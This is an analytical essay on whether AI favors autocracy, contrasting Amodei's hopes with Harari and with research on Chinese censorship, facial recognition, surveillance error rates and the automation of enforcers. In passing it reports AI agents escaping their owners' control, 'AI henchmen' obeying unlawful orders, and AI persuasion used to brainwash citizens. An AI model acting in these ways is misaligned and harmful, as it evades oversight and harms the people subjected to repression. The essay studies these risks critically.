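# Does AI favor autocracy? Amodei's hope for liberal democracy, the objections and the replies

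## What Amodei hopes for, and what "favoring autocracy" could mean

Artificial intelligence can help a government run an economy, fight a war, watch its citizens and change their minds. Writers on technology and politics disagree about which kind of government gains most from that help. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, published in The Atlantic in 2018, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that the advantage may pass to dictatorships. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei expressed the hope that AI could strengthen liberal democracy and help it spread. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a commercial stake in the technology.

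Liberal democracy means rule by elected governments that answer to law, courts, a free press and individual rights. Autocracy means rule by a person or party whom voters cannot remove in free elections. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which scores the world's political systems every year, uses similar definitions. Its latest survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), calls a country an electoral democracy if its elections are free, fair and recurring and if parties can compete on a reasonably level field. A liberal democracy also needs working checks on the executive and a strong rule of law. The report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and only 31 of the democracies were liberal.

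The AI Amodei has in mind was well beyond anything available when the essay appeared. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and the essay covers the five to ten years after it arrives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that such a system would probably arrive if AI kept improving with computing power for just another year or two.

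### The argument of "Peace and governance"

The essay's section on politics begins with disappointed hopes. Richer countries tend toward democracy and peace, but Amodei calls the trend "very loose". American policymakers expected free trade to liberalize China as it grew richer, but China didn't liberalize. Many people expected the internet to weaken dictators, but Amodei finds it plausible that the internet has helped them.

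Amodei concedes that he sees "no strong reason" to believe AI will by its nature advance democracy and peace in the way it will advance health. Politics, unlike medicine, has an opposing side with its own AI. If anything, AI seems to him to favor autocrats, since it will probably make propaganda and surveillance much better, and they rely on both. People will therefore have to push the outcome toward democracy themselves, and Amodei describes the triumph of liberal democracy as "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

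Between countries, Amodei wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that autocracies cannot overpower them and so that democracies can restrain abuses inside autocracies. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI, then offers the benefits to countries that support the coalition. Within countries, he claims that if democracies control the most powerful AI, then AI "may actually structurally favor democracy everywhere".

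The essay denies that AI in itself structurally favors democracy. A few paragraphs later, it suggests that AI might do so in a world where democracies already have the advantage, which is consistent with the earlier denial.

Amodei gives several reasons why the tilt towards democracy should follow. Better health, education and mental well-being should raise support for democracy, as they have to some extent in the past. Information should undermine authoritarian rule wherever the authorities cannot censor it. Dissidents could carry an AI adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Inside democracies, AI could make courts more impartial and help people get the public services they are legally entitled to.

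Some of these reasons depend on the condition more than others. Uncensored information and the dissident's adviser rely on it heavily, because both fail if the regime has the technical means to block them. Fairer courts and better services do not require a lead over anyone, but they help a democracy stay democratic and do little for people living under a dictator. The argument from living standards seems the weakest, judging by Amodei's own examples, because China grew richer and he cites it as a country that failed to liberalize.

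Amodei is also less sure about politics than about medicine. He guesses that the major discoveries in biology could come at ten times today's rate or more, and supports this with an account of how past discoveries happened. He expresses "some optimism" about politics, but calls his ideas for courts and public services "somewhat vague" and allows that they may be "unrealistically utopian".

### Harari's opposing case

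Harari argues that monarchies and oligarchies have been common in history, while democracies are "blips". He thinks liberal democracy did well in the 20th century because the technology of the time happened to suit it, and that AI could change that. AI could make central processing of data more efficient than dispersed decisions, removing an old economic handicap of dictatorships. It could also make surveillance nearly total, and leave masses of people with no economic value and so little political power. Harari hedges these claims with "may" and "might", and he was writing when the state of the art was AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess in four hours.

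The "blip" has since appeared in academic work. *Tearing at the Seams* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research on why democracies arise and why they last. Elites shared power when they needed large armies, tax revenue and educated workers. Democracies then survived because they tended to grow faster, win more of their wars and make better-informed decisions. Advanced AI could weaken each of these supports. Von Knebel thinks the largest threat is the automation of labor and rising inequality, with automated armies and cheap repression contributing. That would make the loss of economic value the most serious item on Harari's list. The ranking is based on the literature and on forecasts of what AI will do, so it is a reasoned guess about a situation no democracy has yet faced.

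### Three meanings of one phrase

Amodei and Harari hardly disagree about surveillance and propaganda. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the phrase "AI favors autocracy", which can mean at least three things.

"Favoring autocracy" can also mean that AI helps autocratic countries gain economically or militarily on democratic ones. Harari gives the example of a government that orders all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to hand over their medical records. Its researchers would have an immense advantage over those in countries that keep such data private. AI that helped both sides equally would not favor autocracy in this sense. How democracies and autocracies compare economically without AI is also uncertain. Von Knebel cites a finding that income per person rises by about 20 percent after a country democratizes, but also reports that studies conflict on whether democracies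 are better at innovation.

"Favoring autocracy" can mean making existing autocrats harder to remove. In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined a North Korea with an AI "much worse than everybody else's" that is still good enough to keep the regime in power. Such a regime has to outmatch only its own subjects, so it hardly matters how it compares with the United States or China.

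It can also mean a slide toward autocracy, in which democracies and half-democratic states become more autocratic. This is a danger even if no foreign dictator gains from it. Amodei points to a gap in American law that lets the government buy the data people share with private companies and analyze it in bulk for surveillance and law enforcement. The gap is older than AI, but AI makes the analysis far more revealing.

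Evidence for one of these claims need not support another. Patel's North Korea is durable but weak, and a country could also grow richer while its rulers become easier to remove. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), a paper on AI and the limits of law, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Many such regimes justify themselves by economic growth. If AI produces that growth, it may also leave many citizens redundant and disaffected, and autonomous software agents may break the law and act against the regime. This argument depends on AI escaping its owners' control, whereas Harari assumed in 2018 that AI would "probably always obey its human masters". Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, also doubt that AI is the "silver bullet" for authoritarians that many people take it to be, and see inherent weaknesses in it. Even people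 who worry about authoritarian AI disagree about whether it makes regimes more durable.

A single statistic can mix different meanings of "favoring autocracy." Nord and colleagues publish a world average of liberal democracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, that weights each country by the size of its economy. It has fallen by more than 36 percent from its peak of 0.60 in 2000. The average falls when an autocracy's economy grows faster than the rest, and also when a large democracy becomes less democratic, so the decline alone doesn't prove that autocracies are getting stronger. Nord and colleagues trace the sharp drop between 2024 and 2025 to the United States, which lost its standing as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, though it remains an electoral democracy on their scale. They describe a rapid concentration of powers in the presidency, with the conduct of elections largely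 unaffected so far. This is a clear move toward autocracy, but it isn't evidence that AI causes such moves. The decline in the world average began around 2000, so for most of that period it must have had other causes.

Amodei now also separates the three dangers and states them more strongly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he lists autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI advice on strategy, and worries that these uses "structurally tend to favor autocracies". In 2024 his worry covered propaganda and surveillance, and he hedged it with "if anything". The later essay discusses separately the dangers of one country gaining power over others, of regimes that nobody can overthrow, and of democratic governments that turn the tools on their own people. Amodei also considers a world in which several powers have powerful AI and none can defeat the rest. He writes that each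 could still repress its own population, because the population would have no powerful AI to defend itself with. A balance of power would therefore limit the strength of one state over another without making repressive regimes any easier to overthrow.

### What the concession leaves in dispute

Critics cannot refute Amodei by showing that AI improves surveillance and propaganda, because he granted this at the start. An argument based on what AI could do for dissidents works against Harari only if democracies really do hold the lead it depends on. It remains unclear whether democracies can meet Amodei's condition, and whether meeting it would be enough.

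The condition is vague. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long? Amodei has partly answered this, saying that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. The comparison doesn't establish what a six-month lead would be worth.

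The word "democracies" is also a problem. A writer in Current Affairs, an American magazine of politics and culture, calls Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies "childlike" and "Manichean". This is unfair to the 2026 essay, which ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors to worry about, directly after the Chinese Communist Party. But the underlying complaint is harder to dismiss, because a country could take the lead in AI as a liberal democracy and still hold it after ceasing to be one. The United States leads in AI, by Amodei's own account, and its score has just dropped.

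Locating the datacenters in democratic countries would not be enough either. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported a November 25 statement in which Amodei insisted that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". If control by democracies requires this, it depends on how well legislatures and courts work as well as on chips.

North Korea, Patel's example, could survive even if democracies had a very large lead, unless that lead produced something that reached the people inside the country. Amodei told Patel he hoped AI might have a "dissolving effect" on authoritarian structures, perhaps by giving everyone in such a country a personal AI model that protects them from surveillance. He added that people once had the same hope for social media and the internet, and that it came to nothing. He said of the new version, "I don't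 know if it would work, but it's worth a try."

A lead may do even less to prevent the slide toward autocracy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different political regimes, from design to use, and finds the same features that enable authoritarianism in both democracies and autocracies. These include mass data pooling, gaps in oversight and too much reliance on automated decisions. It adds that these features do not necessarily depend on accurate or advanced AI. If so, a democracy could have the best models in the world and still damage itself with much cruder ones its agencies already use.

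## Information: central data, censorship and propaganda

In arguing that AI may favor dictatorships, Harari treats government as a form of data processing. In a democracy, many people and institutions process information and make decisions, whereas a dictatorship concentrates both in one place. With 20th-century technology, he says, nobody at the center could process so much information fast enough, which is one reason the Soviet economy lagged far behind the American one. Machine learning changes this because it works better with more data. A dictatorship can ignore privacy and pool whatever it knows about its people, so the concentration that used to hold it back may become its "decisive advantage".

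This argument is strongest for compulsory DNA sequencing and shared medical records. A complete database on a billion people should train much better algorithms than partial records on a million, and DNA data stays accurate even when people fear the government. Most other information a government needs is less reliable, because people can hide or misreport what a factory could produce, what shoppers would pay and what citizens think of their rulers.

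### Could a planner replace the market?

The economic part of Harari's argument reopens the socialist calculation problem, a dispute that began in 1920 over whether a central planner can do without what prices and local knowledge provide. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace it to Ludwig von Mises, who argued that without private ownership of factories and machines, no market prices for them can form, so a planner cannot tell how to use them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that no board could collect the information, because much of it is local, short-lived or hard to put into words.

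In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economize without needing to know why. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) stresses another part of Hayek's argument, that markets also discover and even produce new information. If so, a faster computer working through existing data would still lack the new information that markets generate.

Some supporters of central planning hoped computers would make it work. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and Lange came to describe the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Computers did not rescue the Soviet economy, but they were so weak that their failure is little evidence about whether more powerful ones could.

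Amodei is "somewhat skeptical" that even powerful AI could solve the problem, and thinks governments shouldn't hand over economic policy to it in any case. In a footnote, he compares an economy to a chaotic system, in which small errors grow so quickly that enormous extra computing power improves prediction only a little. He also reports Brynjolfsson's objection that large companies such as Walmart and Uber may now hold enough central data to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could, and that Hayek's view of who has the best local knowledge may need revising.

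Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have since turned the objection into a model. It has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. Each of them puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat, and each works harder when they can expect more of the gains. Ownership matters because a manager who owns the café can still earn something if the deal with headquarters breaks down. The result turns on two numbers:

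- λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- α is the fraction of that effort's ordinary yield that the manager could get without headquarters.

Central ownership always produces more in total if λ > 1 + 3α. For a manager who could get half the yield alone, α is 0.5, so coordination would have to make the effort more than two and a half times as productive to meet this condition. Central ownership can also produce more below that threshold if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

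All this assumes headquarters can obtain the local knowledge. If it stays in the managers' heads, the model reproduces Hayek's conclusion and the managers should own the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI moves knowledge out of people's heads by digitizing records, learning skills from traces of experts at work, and finding patterns that no person could list. For example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts may now know better than the shopkeeper, with detailed sales data from every till.

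This seriously challenges Hayek, but it supports Harari less than it seems to. Walmart learns what people want because customers spend their own money and can shop elsewhere, and it buys its supplies in markets where other firms compete. A ministry that replaced those markets would lose the source of the data. The model also describes firms in general, including firms in democracies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power. That is a reason to fear that democracies could slide toward autocracy, but it doesn't give existing autocracies a lead over their rivals.

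An autocracy doesn't have to abolish prices to benefit from AI. Amodei notes that planners in several East Asian economies helped produce growth of around 10 percent a year with a few policies, such as promoting exports, and suggests that AI finance ministers might do as well or better. The calculation problem doesn't rule that out. But a democracy could use the same advice, so Harari's economic argument now rests only on the claim that autocracies have better data.

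### Where government data does help

The best evidence for that claim comes from Chinese facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied companies that won contracts from public security agencies. These contracts often give a company access to surveillance video. The company can train its algorithms on the video and then reuse them in products for private customers.

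A government contract also brings money and prestige, which might explain a company's later success. The economists therefore compared contracts with agencies that could collect a lot of surveillance video to contracts with agencies that could collect little. Companies with the data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. A related study by the same three economists and Andrew Kao, summarized in MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, also links state spending on AI for political control to further innovation.

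So a government that collects data without much regard for privacy can help its AI industry, as Harari predicted. But the finding covers only one industry and compares Chinese companies with one another, so it doesn't show how much they gain on companies in democracies. It also concerns faces on video, which, like DNA, are data that people can't easily falsify.

### How fear spoils the data

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression damages the data an autocrat needs. Rulers want to silence dissent but also want AI that can recognize it. People who fear punishment keep quiet or disguise what they mean, so the AI has fewer examples to learn from and performs worse as repression increases. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reprints the abstract in which Yang named this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

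In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4 percent of 523 respondents said they censored themselves at least somewhat. Their common motives included avoiding content deletion, account suspension and a police summons.

Yang tested the argument on censorship. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) describes the design in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and used a model from an unnamed Chinese social media company to score how politically sensitive they were. This approximated the tools that working censors use. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, when people start to say what they really think and a ruler most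 needs the censorship to work.

Farrell reports that adding more posts from the same censored platform barely improved accuracy, which counts directly against Harari's picture of one database holding information on a billion people. Posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, which the censors could not reach, improved accuracy significantly. An autocrat's AI may therefore depend on free speech in other countries.

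It is uncertain how much of the damage foreign data can repair. Nathan Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, points out that the puns and coded phrases people use on Weibo may not resemble political talk on Western platforms, and that human reviewers in China still make the final judgment on ambiguous posts. In 2022, protesters against strict COVID-19 measures held up blank sheets of paper, and the authorities were slow to respond to a form of dissent they hadn't seen before. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, presents these limits as grounds for hope.

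Yang and Roberts (2023) warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censored text can also shape AI built in democracies. For *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings, which represent each word by numbers based on the words found near it. The embeddings from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, associated concepts such as democracy and freedom with very different adjectives than the embeddings from Chinese-language Wikipedia did.

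Officials, like citizens, hide information from rulers, and they distort the figures they report whenever their careers depend on them. Farrell, who made this case against Harari in Foreign Affairs with Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, thinks machine learning is very unlikely to solve this political problem. He adds that biased systems can reinforce their own errors and that autocracies have fewer critics to notice them. He calls these claims plausible but says the article did not test them.

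One reply comes from Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who worked with Yang on the encyclopedias. She told Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that automated surveillance might let a government rely less on human informants with interests of their own. A camera that sends footage directly to the capital gives local officials less to falsify. Cameras can record crowds and traffic, but not opinions that nobody expresses.

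Another reply is that Yang's experiment predates today's language models. Text from around the world includes much of what Chinese citizens avoid saying at home, so training a model on it probably reduces the shortage of examples. Roberts objects that if developers build censorship into a Chinese model, it may be poor at politics and therefore poor at recognizing sensitive posts. But a government could presumably keep an unfiltered model for its own censors.

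Accuracy may also matter less than Yang's argument suggests. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, studied automated censorship in China and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They conclude that its main strength is sorting information and profiling users on a large scale, which supports other forms of control. A reader replying to Farrell argued that the Chinese regime has lasted since 1949 without especially good data on what people think. Yang's dilemma is a good reason to doubt that AI will make autocrats well informed, but they may not need to be in order to stay in power.

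### Uncensored AI as a help to dissidents

Amodei argues that repressive governments survive partly by denying people common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. If each person privately despises the ruler but believes the neighbors are loyal, nobody dares to protest. Amodei thinks free information and AI advisers for dissidents could end this isolation, as long as dictators can't block them.

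China shows how a government can prevent this. Probe International's *Innovation Under Ideological Control* (2026) describes rules that require AI systems to pass an ideological test before release and developers to filter their training data for political sensitivity. A source of data qualifies only if 95 to 96 percent of it is acceptable. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex that Chinese models clearly stopped answering questions about forbidden topics, events and people after the government required censorship. Some censorship happens in the app itself. When Pan's conversation with the chatbot DeepSeek about tickets for a section of the Great Wall reached Mao Zedong, the whole chat disappeared.

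*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that censorship always has an economic cost because it makes information more expensive. For AI, that cost seems modest so far. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek and others have built models that compete on the world market, and Pan and Roberts both say that the models perform very well on tasks unrelated to politics. Pan adds that nobody knows how often politics will interrupt an ordinary task, as it did with the tickets.

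Foreign chatbots are even easier to deal with, because the government can block them. Roberts argues that AI has made information more centralized again, after years in which social media scattered it. Most people use the best models, which a few companies own, much as earlier generations relied on a few television channels. China can control what most people use by blocking ChatGPT and controlling the domestic models. People with technical skill can get around the block with a VPN, which disguises their connection. But speakers at an event of the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that supports democracy abroad, said that the authorities cut off VPN access at politically sensitive moments and have compromised many of the services.

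Amodei would answer that democracies with superior AI could create channels that autocracies lack the technical ability to block. He doesn't describe such a channel, and it's hard to see why intelligence would be the deciding factor, because a government that controls the networks can shut down a connection without being able to read it.

Even a chatbot that got through might do less than Amodei hopes. According to a study covered in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), many foreign models are reluctant to help, with major models likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders. A private conversation with a chatbot also doesn't create common knowledge. Someone can learn from it that others are angry without knowing whether those others have heard the same thing. Chinese censors seem to understand the difference. Research that Pan and Roberts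 published with Gary King in 2013 found that the censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that could bring people together to act. An AI adviser would have to help people find and trust each other, which is harder to do in secret than answering questions.

None of this shows that AI must favor the censors. Pan thinks no new technology is bound to favor either governments or citizens. Social media helped people coordinate during the Arab Spring, but democratization didn't follow. Roberts expects a "cat and mouse game", in which citizens learn how the government uses AI and change their behavior. For now, she thinks the centralization of AI mostly helps the censors.

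### Can AI change what people believe?

A ruler who could persuade everyone would have less need for censorship. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that much stronger models, with information about people's daily lives and months or years to influence them, could come close to brainwashing many of them. A government could use such models to keep people loyal despite repression that would otherwise make them rebel.

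Propaganda today often aims only to distract people. Roberts has studied how the Chinese government sometimes floods social media with distracting material, especially during crises. AI makes such material almost free to produce, which could make good information harder to find. Roberts suggests that people might then turn from social media to chatbots, which the government controls in China.

Whether AI can go further and change beliefs is less certain. Roberts sees a lot of evidence that AI writes very persuasively, maybe more so than people. But Amodei's scenario depends on fitting the message to the person, and Roberts says research on such targeting hasn't shown large effects so far. She allows that the studies may have been too small, and that targeting could work on a few important people even if it does little on average.

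That might be enough for a ruler if those few would otherwise lead a protest. Amodei's fear also concerns much stronger models that influence a person over months or years, so weak results from today's targeting don't refute it.

Some experiments show that AI can persuade people to vote a particular way, but Pan told Truex she wasn't sure that the effect would survive outside the laboratory. In an election, she reasoned, every party will use the same tools, and people can pay attention to only so much. Her argument is persuasive for a democracy, but it doesn't apply to a state that owns the chatbots, the news and the schools. Participants in an open society can check an argument against other sources and know that disagreeing with it is safe, so experiments on them can't show what happens to people who have heard one side since childhood and could lose their jobs for doubting it.

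Such conditions might make AI propaganda much stronger, or they might weaken it, because people who know the state controls every channel may discount all of them. The government would have trouble telling which had happened, since citizens afraid to disagree would give the same answers as citizens who believed the propaganda.

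## Surveillance and a ruler's dependence on people

The strongest evidence that AI helps autocrats keep order comes from Chinese police forces in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition reduced protest. The technology was simple by today's standards, so the results are best read as evidence about that period.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

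The economists took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats, from a database built from news reports. They combined these with government procurement records, which showed when local police and other security agencies bought facial recognition. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

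When a prefecture (usually a city and the area around it) had roughly 18 more episodes of unrest, police purchases rose by a little under one contract in the next quarter. In standard deviations, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, a rise of one in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.20 in purchases. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

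Whether the purchases worked is harder to tell. Places with a lot of unrest buy a lot of AI, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. To avoid this problem, the economists used the weather, which the police can't control. On days when people are protesting somewhere in China, thunder, rain and visibility help predict whether a particular place will have a protest. If AI works, weather that usually goes with unrest should lead to fewer protests where the police already own more AI.

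Beraja and colleagues found that it did. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half.

The estimate for AI alone is imprecise. In the main version it is statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level, though it reaches the usual 5 percent level when the economists control for local income, population and government revenue together. Unlike the weather, AI purchases didn't vary by chance, so police forces that bought a lot of AI may also have been stricter in other ways. To check this, the economists looked at AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools. It had no clear effect on unrest, and neither did cameras without AI, which makes it more likely that the police AI itself made the difference.

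The companies gained too. Within two years of winning a first contract from security agencies in a place with recent unrest, a company produced 48.6 percent more software, including software for private customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped fund better AI, which made repression easier.

This supports Harari, but it doesn't prove that AI keeps the Chinese Communist Party in power. Beraja and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not think China's stability rests primarily on AI "(yet)". They measured local unrest, much of which never threatens the regime, so a government can have fewer protests and be no harder to overthrow in a serious crisis.

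### The arithmetic of false alarms

Facial recognition works well when the police already have a suspect. Finding unknown opponents in a whole population is much harder, and Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI will never do it well. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is low, the system flags many innocent people as threats, and if it is high, the system misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's "calibration dilemma".

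Their example is a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. Suppose that "99 percent accurate" means the system flags 99 percent of real threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will catch about ten real threats and flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand flagged people is a real threat, because innocent people vastly outnumber real threats.

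Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. But the result depends on the error rate, which better AI can lower. The police could also run a second check on everyone the first one flagged, and then a third. If each check is 99 percent accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the others, the numbers change quickly:

| Checks | Innocent people still flagged | Real threats still flagged | Share of flagged people who are real threats |
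|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 2 | about 100 | 9.8 | 9% |
| 3 | about 1 | 9.7 | 91% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that if people have to verify each alert, the alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive. Powerful AI could verify the alerts itself. Investigating 10,000 people properly would overwhelm most police departments, but it would be a small job for millions of fast copies of an expert investigator.

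The table depends heavily on the checks being independent. A nurse might walk past a banned demonstration every evening on the way to work. Cameras, phone location and calls to colleagues who joined the protest would all suggest that the nurse took part, and they would all be wrong for the same reason. If one in ten wrongly flagged people looks guilty in every source of data, 1,000 of them will stay on the list however many checks the police add. Yang's dilemma makes such shared errors more likely, because all the data come from the same frightened population.

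People also adapt to surveillance by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or wearing masks, which makes a model trained on last month's behavior less useful. This brings back the calibration dilemma in another form. If real opponents learn to fool each check half the time, three checks in a row will catch only one or two of the ten. The police could relax the checks to catch more of them, but they would then flag more innocent people too. Opponents who give up their phones are safer, but they will find it harder to gather a crowd.

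Finally, a regime may not care much about punishing innocent people. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government has combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly created false positives on purpose, turning depositors' COVID-19 health codes red to stop them from traveling to protest.

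Fear of false alarms can even help a ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people obey because they believe the system detects more than it does. But this fear can also backfire, because people who are punished even when they obey have less reason to obey. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that arbitrary health codes and other unexplained restrictions contributed to the anger behind the blank-sheet protests of 2022, after which Beijing abruptly loosened its rules. So the Chinese government does care about false positives when enough people suffer from them at once, though it seems to care much less when they fall on a minority.

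A regime can therefore reduce the calibration dilemma with better AI and more data, and a brutal enough regime can partly ignore it. Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in calling a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach", and an autocrat doesn't need a perfect one anyway.

### Who will carry out the orders?

A list of opponents is useful to a ruler only if somebody will act on it. Autocrats have always needed police, soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. Amodei argues that this limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He thinks AI would remove that limit.

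For now, dependence on other people still limits rulers. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) replies that "seeing is not enforcing". AI gives rulers unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

Iran is a grim test of this. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke its dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, women kept defying the rules in public, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest protests since 1979. The cameras did not prevent either. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

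The case supports Lian, because the surveillance was of little use without men willing to shoot. But it also gives little reason to put much hope in the conscience of enforcers, because the regime found enough people to carry out a massacre, some of them from abroad.

China's record is more ambiguous. The China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests and other acts of dissent, has recorded a continuing rise in incidents, according to Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. They note that people still protest over unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water, because hiding a complaint online doesn't solve the problem behind it. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, say AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organize and makes corruption harder to hide.

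Rising dissent is consistent with the finding that police AI reduced unrest. There might have been even more protests without it, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge, and the count can also rise because a monitor gets better at finding incidents. But the count does show that one of the most heavily surveilled populations in the world still protests, and the Chinese government still worries about it.

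Autonomous weapons would change the situation much more than better cameras. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, controlled by powerful AI, that could defeat any army and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around. No country has anything like this. He notes that drones in the war in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous and are a tiny fraction of what might be possible. But with such a force, a ruler facing a crowd would no longer have to wonder whether the soldiers would fire. Amodei mainly fears that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

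The same problem arises in government offices. *Law-Following AI*, a paper on designing AI agents to obey the law, warns of "AI henchmen", AI agents working for a government that might follow unlawful orders more readily than human employees would. Developers could train AI to refuse such orders, but a dictator who controls the training has no reason to want that.

### Watching the officials, or replacing them

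A ruler can benefit from AI long before it replaces every enforcer. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarizes an argument he made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that dictators distrust capable subordinates, because a general who can win a war can also lead a coup. They often promote loyal mediocrities and end up with a badly run state. AI might let them escape this trade-off by watching their subordinates more closely or by doing without them.

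China has tried monitoring its officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. In this case, the ruler's dependence on officials protected them from monitoring.

That protection may not last. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot see everything they do or think. AI can now merge and analyze records that used to sit in separate systems, so leaders can find and punish disloyal officials on a large scale. This weakens Lian's argument, because an enforcer who expects to be caught is less likely to disobey. But surveillance might not stop a mass refusal, such as half an army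 staying in its barracks, because everyone already knows who is disobeying.

AI has started to replace some of the people rulers depend on, though on a small scale. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. The head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters are AI-generated, and that nobody will arrest them or search their homes. Gunitsky adds that such presenters won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2025, Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations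 within two years.

Announcements like these are easy to make, and presenting the news is much easier to automate than arresting someone. Even if automation lets a police force employ fewer people, the force may still need all of them in a crisis.

### Workers who lose their leverage

Rulers also depend on people who don't enforce their rule, such as workers, who produce goods, pay taxes and can go on strike. Harari feared in 2018 that if AI made most people economically unnecessary, they would lose political power as well. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* similarly argues that replacing human labor with AI would concentrate wealth in a few hands and leave civil society less able to resist.

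Automation could weaken citizens' power over their government even without surveillance. Suppose a general strike shuts down ports, factories and power stations. A government that needs the workers has to negotiate or force them back to work. If machines can do the work instead, the government can wait out the strike. It could still support its citizens generously, but they would have little leverage if it stopped.

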